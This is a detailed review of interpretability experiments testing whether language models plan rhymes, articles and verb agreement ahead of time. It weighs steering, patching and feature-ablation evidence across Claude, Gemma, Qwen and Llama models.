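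The graphs also leave out part of what attention does. Because the method takes the attention patterns as given, it can show that the "rabbit" features contribute to the last word, but it can't explain why the later position attends to the line break. In another of the paper's examples, about the opposite of "small", one crucial step seems to work by changing where the model attends, which the graph can't show. The researchers rely most on the changes in the model's output, which come from the original model and don't require the graph to be complete.

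Those changes still come from activations far outside their normal range. Setting a feature to minus ten times its usual strength does more than remove the planned word, and may suppress it. The sensible alternative endings and the position sweep make general damage to the model an unlikely explanation, but the percentages don't measure how strongly the plan influences the model in normal use.

Researchers outside Anthropic also can't repeat the experiment, because the company hasn't released the model's weights. They can run the prompt on open models, but the results may differ. Nainani and colleagues tried it on Gemma-2-2B and found improvisation.

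### Tests on later Claude models

Anthropic has since studied the same couplet in a much more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

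At the line break, the description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited it, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then turned both versions back into activations. The difference between them, Δ, gave a steering direction, which they added to the activation **h** at the line break, in one layer:

new **h** = **h** + α‖**h**‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength of the change relative to the size of the original activation. When the change was strong enough, "rabbit" no longer appeared, and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". But the steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one that ended with "a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer or be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstruction may not fully preserve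 it.

The experiment supports forward planning in a newer model, using a method that doesn't depend on the earlier transcoder. It provides less evidence about backward planning. In the published example, the model wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse", which differs from the original line in only two words, and "starving" would have suited a mouse equally well. The descriptions are also unreliable evidence. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) warns that they can contain false statements, such as that the text included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" when it didn't.

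A different couplet provides some evidence about the middle of the line. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for directions in activation space that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. For each layer ℓ, they calculated how a small change in an activation there affects the final layer at the same or a later position, and averaged over positions and 1,000 prompts:

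J_ℓ = average of ∂**h**_final,t′ / ∂**h**_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t

Combining this matrix with the unembedding step gives a direction for every token in the vocabulary. The researchers can then swap the amounts of two words in an activation and leave the rest unchanged.

The researchers gave the model the line "The soldier marched into the night,". At the start of the next line, "fight" was already prominent, and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When they replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead. "Light" still rhymes with "night", unlike "green" in the carrot couplet, and the word before it changed to fit.

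However, Gurnee and colleagues made this exchange at every token position, including the one where the model chose between "coming" and "morning". The direction for "light" might have favoured "morning" there by association, even if the model had no plan at the start of the line. An exchange at the line break alone would be better evidence of planning.

The couplet is also a single example. For their systematic test, the researchers used 50 factual questions that require an unstated intermediate step, such as the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Swapping the intermediate concept, for instance "spider" for "ant", changed the answer to match in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The researchers give no comparable figure for rhymes.

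## Steering rhymes and answers in 23 open models

The original rabbit experiment needed a transcoder, which takes days to train on a powerful graphics processor even for a modestly sized model. Maar and colleagues developed a simpler version and ran it on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from the Gemma2, Gemma3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. They tested both base models, trained only to predict text, and instruction-tuned models, trained further to follow instructions.

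### Building a vector from rhyming lines

The researchers chose ten rhyme families, sets of rhyming words such as "king" and "ring". They arranged the families in 20 pairs, with each family as the original rhyme in two pairs and the target in two others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 105 opening lines for each family. The researchers used 85 to calculate steering vectors and kept 20 for testing. If too many of a family's 85 lines ended in the same word, the researchers replaced all 85 with five lines ending in each of 17 different words.

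In terms of the activations **h**, the vector for steering from one family to another is:

**s** = 1.5 × (average **h** for the target family − average **h** for the original family)

The paper's formula doesn't divide by the number of lines, but its text describes averages. Dividing is also standard in this method, *difference of means*, as described in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025).

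The researchers added **s** at one token only, either the last word of the opening line or the line break after it. For each model and pair of families, they kept the layer and position where steering worked best, so their results are best cases. For each test line, they sampled the second line 50 times, which gave 1,000 couplets per family without steering and 1,000 per pair with it.

### The regeneration test

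As with the rabbit couplet, a changed rhyme alone doesn't show backward planning, so Maar and colleagues also tested whether the rest of the second line led up to the rhyme. Their test works like this:

1. The model receives "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick" and writes "And stood for years, enduring every trick".
2. The researchers delete the opening line, so nothing in the text calls for a rhyme with "brick".
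3. They delete the last word as well, leaving "And stood for years, enduring every".
4. The model writes a new last word, and they check whether it rhymes with "brick".

If the model had chosen its earlier words without regard to the rhyme, "trick" should have no special advantage over, say, "storm". If the new words often rhyme with the missing opening line, the earlier words must have made that rhyme more likely. Some will rhyme by accident, so the researchers estimated a chance level from the average rate at which the new words belonged to the other rhyme families.

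The same test works on steered lines. When the researchers steered the brick couplet towards rhymes with "pain", the preferred second line became "And stood for years, enduring sun and rain". A model can easily guess "rain" after "sun and" without seeing the opening line.

### Results across model sizes

In all 23 models, regeneration produced the right rhyme family more often than chance. Larger models generally rhymed more consistently than smaller ones, and instruction-tuned models did better than their base versions. However, the instruction-tuned Gemma3 with 1 billion parameters rhymed slightly better than the instruction-tuned Qwen3 with 8 billion.

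Steering produced the target rhyme about as often as the unsteered models rhymed correctly. The clear exceptions were Gemma3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, two base models that rhymed poorly even without steering. Regenerating from steered lines also produced rhymes in the target family at close to the usual rate, so steering had changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

The researchers also compared the models' predictions with and without steering at each token of the second line. In one couplet, steering Gemma3 27B from an "-ee" rhyme to an "-ight" rhyme changed its top prediction for the word after the opening "Now" from "it" to "all". Steering would not be expected to change the second word if the model only stored a sound for use at the end of the line. These early changes were more common in larger and instruction-tuned models.

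Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal in such models and begins at 1 billion parameters or below. But all their rhyme measures rise with rhyming ability, so part of the apparent growth in planning may come from larger models attempting more rhymes. When they kept only the cases with reliable rhymes, the measures agreed less with one another. Among these cases, a model whose predictions changed earlier in the line did not necessarily rhyme better.

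The vectors also controlled the rhyme family much better than the particular word. When the researchers tried to make a line end in "night" instead of "light", or the reverse, steering changed the probability of either word by at most 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in Gemma3 27B. But in Claude 3.5 Haiku, suppressing "rabbit" made the model switch to "habit" almost every time when the rest of the line stayed fixed. The open models may select a sound early and the word later, or the word may be harder to change with a vector at one position.

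### Where steering worked

Steering at the last word of the opening line had an effect in every model, usually in the lower layers. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) tested models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters by replacing the whole activation at the line break. This redirected the rhyme in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.

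For Gemma3 27B, Maar and colleagues also blocked later tokens from attending to the last word of the opening line, the line break after it, or both. Blocking both made the model rhyme poorly. It still planned well when only one was blocked, but its regeneration rate was highest when it could attend to both. The two positions therefore provide overlapping information, and steering only one leaves some of the original information in place.

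Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, steered Gemma 2 2B with similar vectors at a later position, the last token of a prompt that stopped just before the rhyme word. In 2,520 attempts, the target never became the model's top prediction. The first version of the paper concluded that only transcoder features could reveal planning. A revised version limits this claim to the six methods tested because of Maar and colleagues' results.

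### Two attention heads in Gemma2 9B

If the rhyme information sits at the end of the first line, the model must move it to the words of the second. It does this through attention heads, separate units that independently select which earlier tokens to read. Maar and colleagues searched the instruction-tuned Gemma2 9B for heads that read from the direction of the steering vector and found two, in layers 30 and 31.

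They took four couplets and cut off the second line of each at a point where steering strongly changed the next word. They then ran the model without steering, but replaced the output of these two heads at the last token with their output from the steered run. The table shows the score of the steered continuation's first token minus the score of the original continuation's first token, so a positive number means the steered token scored higher.

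| Original continuation | Steered continuation | No steering | Two heads replaced | Full steering | Effect recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| every trick | sun and rain | −2.60 | 4.61 | 5.48 | 89% |
| in vain | quite sick | −3.37 | 1.47 | 4.77 | 59% |
| where true joy will sing | bathed in golden light | −14.50 | 2.06 | 3.39 | 93% |
| day and the night | the ages they sing | −4.94 | −1.07 | 0.93 | 66% |

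The last column is the change from replacing the heads divided by the change from full steering. For the first couplet, this is (4.61 + 2.60) / (5.48 + 2.60), or 89%. For the fourth couplet, replacing the two heads recovers 66% of the effect, but the model's original continuation is still more likely.

This is useful evidence because the tokens that change come before the rhyme. "Sun" doesn't rhyme with "pain", but it starts a phrase that ends in "rain". The text up to that point is the same in every run, so differences in earlier wording can't explain the result.

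Throughout the second line, both heads attend to the last word of the opening line and to the line break, but they strongly affect the next word only at certain points, usually near the end. Later MLP layers turn the information the heads copy into predictions of particular words. This information may therefore be available from the start of the second line without shaping most of it. The test used only four couplets from one model, so it can't establish how general this is. It shows that the heads are sufficient to transmit much of an artificial change, but not that ordinary rhyming requires them.

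### Rhymes that share a theme

Words that rhyme can also share a theme. "Night", "light" and "bright" all suit a poem about the sky, while "wing", "sing" and "spring" suit one about birds. So the opening lines for two rhyme families may differ in subject as well as sound, and a steering vector made by subtracting their averages would contain both differences. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) calls difference-of-means vectors entangled because one direction can contain several concepts.

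*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) measured how serious the problem can become in a test on ten concepts unrelated to rhyme, where about 90% of the examples came from one group of topics. A steering vector based on averages pointed largely in the direction of that topic (cosine similarity 0.849, where 1 means the same direction). Its steering score was 46% lower than that of a vector built from balanced examples. The imbalance was deliberate, and the rhyming lines are probably much less skewed.

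The steering vector must carry something about sound, because the rhymes can't be explained by theme or by a word-ending token shared across the rhyme family. A vector that only pushed models towards the theme of sky would produce "moon" and "stars" as well as "light", but steered models produce the target rhyme about as often as they rhyme without steering. Between 51% and 72% of the rhyming words, depending on the model family, are single tokens with no separate token for the ending, and the results barely changed when Maar and colleagues used only lines whose last word was a single token in every model.

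A change of theme could still explain some of the words before the rhyme. Steering turned "Soaring above where true joy will sing" into "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The model might have written "golden" because it planned to end on "light", or because steering had pushed it towards writing about light in general.

The unsteered regeneration test has the same weakness. That couplet's first line ends in "a bird's wing", and a second line about birds may end in "sing" without any plan to rhyme. The chance level doesn't correct for this, because it measures how often the other rhyme families appear rather than how often "sing" would end a line about birds that didn't need to rhyme. A model might also keep writing until a rhyming word happens to fit, then end the line there. Maar and colleagues did see lines in which a suitable rhyme came too early.

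Averaging over 85 varied lines reduces the influence of any single subject, but not of subjects that a whole rhyme family shares. A test could keep the theme nearly constant by using opening lines that differ only in a final synonym, such as "rock" and "stone". If steering between them still changed the words in the middle of the next line, theme would be a much less likely explanation.

Maar and colleagues also tried another kind of vector, the difference between a sparse autoencoder feature for words like "night" and one for words like "deep". For one opening line, it produced the target rhyme in 832 of 1,000 attempts. Because this vector doesn't come from averaging two sets of poems, it is less likely to reflect differences in their subjects. But the researchers didn't run the regeneration test on these lines, so the result concerns only the rhyme.

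### Steering an answer and its article

Maar and colleagues also tested planning in question answering, using the choice between "a" and "an". They formed ten pairs of similar nouns, one taking "an" and the other "a", such as "eye" and "heart" or "elephant" and "whale". They steered in both directions within each pair, which gave 20 tasks. To calculate the steering vectors, they used 13 questions per noun that strongly suggested that noun, and they used five more for testing. They also wrote seven neutral questions per pair that either noun could answer, such as "What large mammal is endangered?"

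Every prompt began with two worked examples, answered "a bicycle" and "an airplane", and ended with "Answer:", so the model had to choose "a" or "an" before the noun. The researchers steered at a single token around the end of the question, before the answer began.

Steering from a noun like "eye" to one like "heart" made the target noun more common, and the articles shifted to match, with "an" becoming rarer and "a" more common. This shift appeared in all 23 models, both on neutral questions and on questions that strongly suggested the original noun. On neutral questions, it was stronger in instruction-tuned models. On questions that suggested the original noun, the target appeared much less often than it did on questions that suggested the target, perhaps because the answer depends on information at several positions.

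Maar and colleagues take the change of article as evidence of backward planning. But the nouns in each pair always take different articles, so the averages for "eye" and "heart" may differ partly because the model is already preparing to write "an" or "a". Adding the vector could then change the article directly, even if the planned noun had no effect on it.

*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem in a logic task with two possible labels, "entailment" and "contradiction". When the two sets of examples have different labels, the steering vector encodes the label, and adding it may simply override the model's answer.

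The change in nouns partly answers this objection. If a question asks which organ we see with, forcing the model to write "a" would be unlikely to make it answer "heart", so the vector probably also carries information about the noun. Neutral questions are less informative, because "an" could itself make "elephant" a better answer than "whale". Even if the vector carries the noun, it could carry the article separately, with each part affecting its own word.

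One could check this by estimating the difference between "a" and "an" from unrelated nouns and removing it from the steering vector. If the article still changed along with the noun, the noun would be the more likely cause. In Qwen-3, Hanna and Ameisen instead blocked every indirect route from the planned noun to the article to see how much of the effect was direct.

### Separating the verb from the number

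A smaller experiment on Gemma3 27B included a control for the verb between the prompt and the answer. Each prompt was a question such as "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?", followed by "Now there". The correct next word was "is" if the answer was 1 and "are" if it was 3, and without steering the model produced the correct verb at least 97.5% of the time. Maar and colleagues used 30 questions per answer to calculate the steering vectors and 10 to test them.

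Steering from 3 towards 1 produced "is" in 9.4% of cases and the answer "1" in 9.0%. On the question about the keys, the figures were 93% and 58%. To test whether "is" alone led to "1", the researchers added "is" to the prompt without steering. The model never answered "1", so the vector must have carried some information that affected the number independently of the verb.

This is good evidence of forward planning on at least one question. There were only ten test questions, however, so a single one at 93% would account for nearly all of the 9.4% average. The result also doesn't show that the planned number caused the verb to change. Steering in the other direction, from 1 towards 3, changed the verb to "are" in 52.8% of cases but never produced the answer "3". Unless the model was planning another number, such as 2, the vector changed the verb directly by making the coming phrase plural.

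## Finding where the rhyme is held

Maar and colleagues showed that steering a model at the end of the first line can control the rhyme, but their results tell us less about where the model normally gets the rhyme from. Ma and Rui compared what a probe can decode at each position with what happens to the rhyme when they changed the activation there. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters.

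### Decoding the rhyme at the line break

The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 1,200 couplets on varied subjects. They cut the second line of each couplet short, let the models complete it, and stored the models' activations. They then trained linear probes on 1,000 of the couplets to predict the word each model ended the line with, and tested the probes on the other 200.

In the largest model of each family, the probes were much more accurate at the last word of the first line and at the line break than at any word of the second line. Accuracy at the last word peaked in the early layers, as expected, since that word sets the rhyme. The result at the line break is more interesting because a line break has no sound.

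As a control, Ma and Rui trained similar probes on 1,200 passages of general text. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than guesses based on how common each token is, so activations don't generally reveal a word that far ahead. In the couplets, the rhyme word also came about eight tokens after the line break on average, but the probes predicted it far better.

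However, the control doesn't show that the model had chosen a word. The last word of a couplet has to rhyme with the word just before the line break, and general text seldom has such a constraint. A probe that detected only the sound of "fright" could guess "night" fairly often.

The signal also grew with scale. For each model, Ma and Rui measured the gap in probe accuracy between the line break and the first word after it, using the layer where that gap was largest. In Gemma-3, the gap rose from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. The gap was indistinguishable from zero in the Qwen3 and Llama-3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, but clearly positive in the largest model of each family. If decoding were enough to show that a model has a plan, the largest model in all three families would have one at the line break.

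### Replacing "fright" with "fear"

Ma and Rui then used activation patching to find out which of these activations affect the rhyme. One prompt has the first line "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and the start of a second, "and hoped that". A natural ending is "dawn would end the night". The other prompt is identical except that "fear" replaces "fright". The test has three steps:

1. The model processes the "fear" prompt, and the researchers store its activation at one layer, at either the last word of the first line or the line break.
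2. The model processes the "fright" prompt, with the stored activation in place of its own at the same layer and position.
3. The model completes the line 20 times, and the researchers count how often the last word rhymes with "fear".

In one successful case, the model wrote "and hoped that someone would appear", although the first line still ended in "fright".

The other pairs were "doom" and "dread", "bliss" and "joy", "dark" and "night", and "grief" and "pain". The words in each pair are close in meaning, so a patch changes the required sound much more than the subject. This largely avoids the problem of shared themes in averaged steering vectors.

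To check that the patch didn't just disrupt the model, the researchers tried two other replacements at the last word in Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B: a vector of zeros and a vector from an unrelated sentence about the weather. Neither produced more than a few rhymes with the other word, while the real patch reached 90% in Qwen3-32B and 96% in Gemma-3-27B on the "fright" prompt.

### The handoff in Gemma-3-27B

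Only Gemma-3-27B made substantial use of the line break. In its early layers, patching the last word was very effective, while patching the line break did little. Around layer 30, the effect at the last word dropped sharply and the effect at the line break rose, peaking at layer 33, where 63% of the completed lines had the new rhyme. Ma and Rui call this shift a *representational handoff*.

The change with depth indicates at which layers the model moves the information. A patch at layer 33 leaves the layers below it unchanged, so it can only affect what later tokens receive from that position in the layers above. If patching the last word no longer works at layer 33, later tokens must already have the information they need from that word, or get it from somewhere else. Gemma-3-27B seems to copy the rhyme from the last word to the line break by about layer 30, and then from the line break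 to the words of the second line.

In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the line break had almost no effect at any layer, while patching the last word redirected up to 74% and 86% of the lines. The difference isn't due to spreading the information over several layers, because the results were similar when Ma and Rui replaced the activations at every layer at once:

| Model | New rhyme after patching the last word | New rhyme after patching the line break |
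|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Gemma-3 12B is perhaps the clearest case of a model that encodes the rhyme at the line break without using it there. A probe predicted the rhyme better at the line break than at the next word, but when the researchers replaced everything the model had computed at the line break, none of 100 completions changed rhyme. The result for Qwen3 0.6B means little, since even patching the last word rarely produced the new rhyme.

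Ma and Rui repeated the comparison with steering vectors calculated from 100 prompts for each of ten rhymes. In Gemma-3-27B, steering at the line break produced the target rhyme in 85% to 95% of lines across layers 30 to 40. It again had no clear effect in the other two large models. Model size can't be the only reason for the difference, because Maar and colleagues could also steer the much smaller Gemma2 9B at the line break.

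Maar and colleagues also found that Gemma3 27B still rhymed well when its second line couldn't attend to the line break. This is compatible with the patching result. In the patched run, the last word of the first line carries "fright" and the line break carries "fear", and the model usually rhymes with "fear". When the line break is unavailable, the model can apparently get the rhyme from the last word instead. Patching the line break is thus enough to redirect the rhyme, even though the model can rhyme without attending to it.

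### Why the intervals are wide

The peak of 63% comes from 100 completions, 20 for each of five prompt pairs. The completions of one prompt aren't independent evidence about couplets in general, because they share the same words and rhymes. If "fear" is easy to rhyme, all 20 completions are more likely to succeed.

Ma and Rui therefore treat the pair as the unit of independence and use a *cluster bootstrap*. They draw five pairs at random from the original five, allowing repeats, and average the redirect rates of the drawn pairs. They do this 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the averages as the interval, which runs from 48% to 78% at layer 33. The rates for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%.

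Treating the completions as independent would make the result look more precise. The researchers calculated the interval that way for the similar figure of 67% in the table, and it runs only from 57% to 75%. Even the wider interval may be too narrow, since five pairs allow only 126 different combinations and can't represent all the ways couplets vary. But this uncertainty is too small to explain the contrast between Gemma-3-27B and the other large models.

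### Following the rhyme through five attention heads

If the line break gets the rhyme from the last word, attention must carry it there. Ma and Rui first patched attention heads one at a time at the line break, in layers 27 to 45 of Gemma-3-27B, and found no measurable effect. They then ranked the heads by how strongly they attended from the line break to the last word. The top three gave that word 95% to 99% of their attention. Patching these three together had almost no effect, but patching the top five produced the new rhyme in 46% of lines.

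To test the route itself, they used *path patching*, which *Interpretability in the Wild (2022)* introduced in a study of GPT-2. The method limits a patch to chosen connections. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, explain the idea with a small network. Its two layers, f₀ and f₁, each add their output to a running total, so the input *x* can reach the output by four paths. Giving each path its own copy of the input makes them visible:

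output = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

This is the original network when all four copies are equal. Changing only x₃ tests the path through both layers, because the other three copies don't change.

Ma and Rui's version has two stages. They first run the model on the "fright" prompt, with the last word's activation replaced by the one from the "fear" prompt, and record what each selected head writes at the line break. They then run it on the unaltered "fright" prompt, replacing only those heads' outputs at the line break with the recorded ones. The last word's activation still carries "fright", so any route that bypasses the selected heads at the line break still favours the old rhyme.

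Patching five heads produced the new rhyme in 57% of the lines. Replacing the whole activation at the line break in the best single layer produced it in 63%, so the five heads recovered about 90% of that effect. Patching random sets of heads, heads that attended to the comma, or MLPs at the line break recovered none of it. Adding more heads didn't help, and with 15 the rate fell to 32%.

The 90% figure is a rough estimate, since its interval extends beyond 100% and the simpler patch of the same five heads recovered 73%. The two prompts are identical up to the last word, so the two procedures may insert very similar values, and part of the difference could be noise from using only five pairs.

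It also tests whether the five heads are sufficient, but not whether the model needs them. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use a more demanding test. They change every path except the supposedly important ones and check whether the output stays the same. They tried this on induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue a repeated sequence. A plausible account of which paths mattered to these heads in a two-layer model explained only 28% of their effect. A similar test on Gemma-3-27B would keep the five heads on "fright" and switch every other path to "fear".

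### Changing the cue or changing the plan

Patching the last word of the first line changes the information that the rhyme depends on. In the earliest layers, where several of Ma and Rui's examples come from, this is almost the same as editing the prompt. The patch would also change the rhyme in a model that improvises. Such a model could generate most of the second line without representing its ending, then attend to the first line just before the final word, retrieve "fear" instead of "fright", and output "appear".

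Hanna and Ameisen describe a mechanism of this kind in larger Qwen-3 models. These models do little planning when they begin the second line. Near its end, features that mark the end of a line of verse indicate where the model should attend to find the rhyme. This fits Ma and Rui's result for Qwen3-32B, where the last word mattered but the line break didn't.

Ma and Rui count a position as a causally active planning site if a patch there redirects the rhyme. Taken literally, this test would make the last word of the first line a planning site in almost every model that can rhyme, including one that never plans. Ma and Rui avoid that conclusion by treating only the line break in Gemma-3-27B as a planning site, but redirecting the rhyme there may not show planning either. The five heads copy information from the last word, and that information might be only the sound the next line has to end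 on. An improvising model could look up that sound at the line break as easily as at the last word.

The scores can't show whether the line break carried a specific word ("end on *appear*") or only a rhyme ("rhyme with *fear*"), because a line counts as redirected if it ends on any word in the new rhyme family. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, suppressing "rabbit" led to "habit", so the line break there affected the choice between two words with the same rhyme.

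The researchers also don't score the words the model writes before the rhyme, and the prompts fix the first few words of the second line. In the published example, "someone would" leads naturally to "appear", and "dawn would end the" leads naturally to "night". A single pair of lines can't show that the patch caused this difference in wording, because a model sampled twice from the same prompt may also write two different lines.

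The result for Gemma-3-27B is therefore good evidence that the line break helps determine the sound of a word several tokens later. It doesn't establish explicit planning, because it doesn't identify a particular word or show a change in the words leading up to it. Because each pair of prompts keeps the theme nearly constant, researchers could use the same prompts for a further test, in which they patch the line break and then apply Maar and colleagues' regeneration test to the completed lines.

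### An effect just before the measured word

The position of an effect can be misleading in another way. In a single-author preprint, Jacopin tried to repeat Anthropic's position sweep on two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. One prompt was a four-line poem with a third line ending in "about" and an unfinished last line, "And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed transcoder features for rhymes with "about", injected one for "around" at each token in turn, and measured the probability that "around" would be the next word after the prompt.

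In Gemma, that probability was about 0.00000005 at every position except the last, where it was 0.457. In Llama, the probability of another injected word, "that", reached 0.777. The first version of the paper called the last token the planning site and presented the result as a replication. A correction in July 2026 withdrew this part of the claim. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the injection had worked at the line break, several words before the rhyme, but in Gemma and Llama it had no effect there.

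The difference matters because the last token of this prompt comes immediately before the measured word. Jacopin chose features whose output points towards particular words. Injecting such a feature at the last token can raise the word's score directly, without the model storing or planning anything. If the feature were injected at an earlier token, attention would have to carry its effect forward to the last one. A model that improvises would therefore also show a sharp peak at the last position.

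Jacopin tested this explanation in a second preprint, in September 2026, by injecting randomly chosen features. In all ten trials on Gemma and nine of ten on Llama, the random feature also raised the probability of its own favoured token most when injected at the last position. The probabilities were far lower than with the rhyme features, so the size of the original effect depends on the feature. But almost any feature would be expected to have its largest effect at that position. The features that Jacopin suppressed were also inactive at the last token, so suppressing them there removed no existing plan.

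A fairer test gives the model a whole line to write. Jacopin ended the prompt at the line break before the fourth line and injected the feature there. With one set of transcoder features for Gemma, "around" became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, and in none without the intervention. The rhyme hardly changed. A typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out", still rhymes with "about".

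The original scoring rule nearly hid this because it counted lines that repeated "around" or followed it with a word such as "found". By that rule, the number of lines ending in a rhyme for "around" rose from 21 to 38. When Jacopin counted only lines without the injected word, the number fell from 17 to 0. This recount wasn't part of the original design, but it shows how an injected word can produce an apparent change of plan by altering the text that follows it.

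Replacing the whole activation at the line break in Gemma 2 2B, which doesn't depend on choosing the right features, also left the rhyme almost unchanged. Jacopin tested this on pairs of poems that differed only in the last word of the third line. Like the feature injections, the patch affected the start of the new line more than its end. The line opened with the other poem's rhyme word in 33 of 1,260 samples, compared with 4 without the patch. The activations at the two line breaks differed, so they carried some information about the preceding word, but the model made little or no use of it for the rhyme.

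Llama rhymed too rarely on these prompts for the same test to work. Jacopin therefore describes the planning site in small models as "not recovered" rather than refuted, and suggests that larger models may behave differently. Ma and Rui's results for small models agree with Jacopin's, but those for Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B show that greater size doesn't reliably make the line break matter.

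## Whether the planned word shapes the words before it in Qwen-3

Most of the patching experiments on couplets score only the last word of a line, so they can't show whether the earlier words were leading up to it. Hanna and Ameisen tested the earlier words directly in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They started with grammar, where a later word determines the form of an earlier one, then moved on to couplets, where many different lines can lead to the same rhyme.

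### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

In the first task, each prompt contains a complete example and an unfinished sentence, such as "Someone who studies living organisms is a biologist. Someone who handles financial records is". A model has to anticipate "accountant" within one forward pass, the run of the model that produces one token. An earlier version of the paper, *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?*, included this restriction in its definition of planning.

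The prompts describe 458 professions and other concrete nouns, of which 353 take "a" and 105 take "an". A second task uses subtraction. For example, "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" should continue with "is", because the number after it will be 1. A third task requires the correct Spanish article, "el" or "la", for 411 nouns. The researchers measured *recall*, which is how often the model produces a particular word in the cases that require it.

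| Task | Recall of the more common word | Recall of the less common word |
|---|---|---|
| a / an | "a": over 80% in every model | "an": zero at 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, rising to over 80% at 14 billion |
| are / is | "are": high in every model | "is": poor below 8 billion parameters, perfect from 8 billion |
| el / la | "el": generally high, but not perfect | "la": higher in larger models, but never above 60% |

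When the small models failed with "is", they could still do the subtraction but didn't use the result to choose the verb. When given the correct verb, every model went on to give the correct number. Even with the wrong verb, the small models usually gave the correct number, producing phrases like "there are 1 dog".

The models with 14 and 32 billion parameters reacted differently to a wrong verb. After an incorrect "is", they tended to answer 1, even though the subtraction gave a larger number. In these models, the verb can therefore influence the number as well as the reverse, so agreement between them in a finished sentence doesn't show which influenced the other.

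### Removing and amplifying the planned noun

To find out whether the noun influences the article, Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders to trace the features behind each choice. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" are already active at the word "is". These features activate others that promote the beginning of "accountant", which in turn activate features that promote "an".

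The researchers then looked for similar features in every prompt. They counted a feature as representing the planned word if it was active at the prompt's last token and either promoted that word (or its beginning) or had that word in at least five of the ten texts that activated the feature most strongly.

The researchers set these features to zero when a model had chosen the correct article and multiplied them by five when it had chosen the wrong one. In the "an" cases, zeroing the features made the correct article less likely, and amplifying them made it much more likely. This worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models as well as the largest one. In the "a" cases, neither change had much effect.

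As a control, the researchers repeated both interventions on the same number of random features active at the same token. Zeroing these features occasionally did some harm, but amplifying them didn't help. The improvement in the "an" cases therefore depends on which features the researchers amplify.

The results probably differ between "a" and "an" because "a" is more common. A model without information about the upcoming noun can choose "a" and usually be right, so it needs that information mainly when the correct article is "an". If the researchers remove the features for "therapist", the model can still default to "a". A correct "a" is therefore little evidence of planning, and the experiment doesn't show that the models plan when they write "a therapist".

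The results for "is" and "are" follow the same pattern, with effects only in the "is" cases. However, the models had more features for the number 1 than for larger numbers, so the difference may partly reflect which features the transcoders found. In Spanish, the interventions had little effect because few features for the planned nouns were active.

The number of active features also helps explain the intermediate results of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Many features for the planned noun were active when these models correctly chose "an", but far fewer were active when they failed. Amplifying the features that were still active in those failures made "an" much more likely, so the connection from noun to article must already exist in these models. They seem to fail partly because they don't represent the noun strongly enough. The two smallest models seldom had any active features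 for the planned noun.

### Blocking the indirect routes

A feature for "accountant" could promote "an" without any step that works out which article the noun needs. If the vector that the feature adds to the residual stream happened to resemble the unembedding vector for "an", the feature would raise that word's score directly. Together with a general tendency to produce an article, this could be enough for the model to choose the right one.

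Hanna and Ameisen tested this by repeating the interventions while holding all other features at their original values, so the change could affect the output only directly. Zeroing the planned-word features then did less harm, and amplifying them lowered the probability of the correct article as often as it raised it. Much of the original effect must therefore pass through other features that respond to the planned noun.

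This result addresses a weakness in Maar and colleagues' experiment on articles, where the steering vector might have encoded the article separately from the noun. Hanna and Ameisen chose their features for their connection to the noun, and on their own these features don't reliably produce the right article. But freezing every other feature blocks all the indirect routes at once, so the evidence that the main route runs through the features for "an" comes from the attribution graphs. A more specific test would freeze only those features.

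Hanna and Ameisen also amplified the planned-word features while the models continued children's stories. The models often wrote the noun, but seldom put "a" or "an" before it. They take this as further evidence that the features don't promote the article directly. The noun may influence the article only where the sentence already calls for an article.

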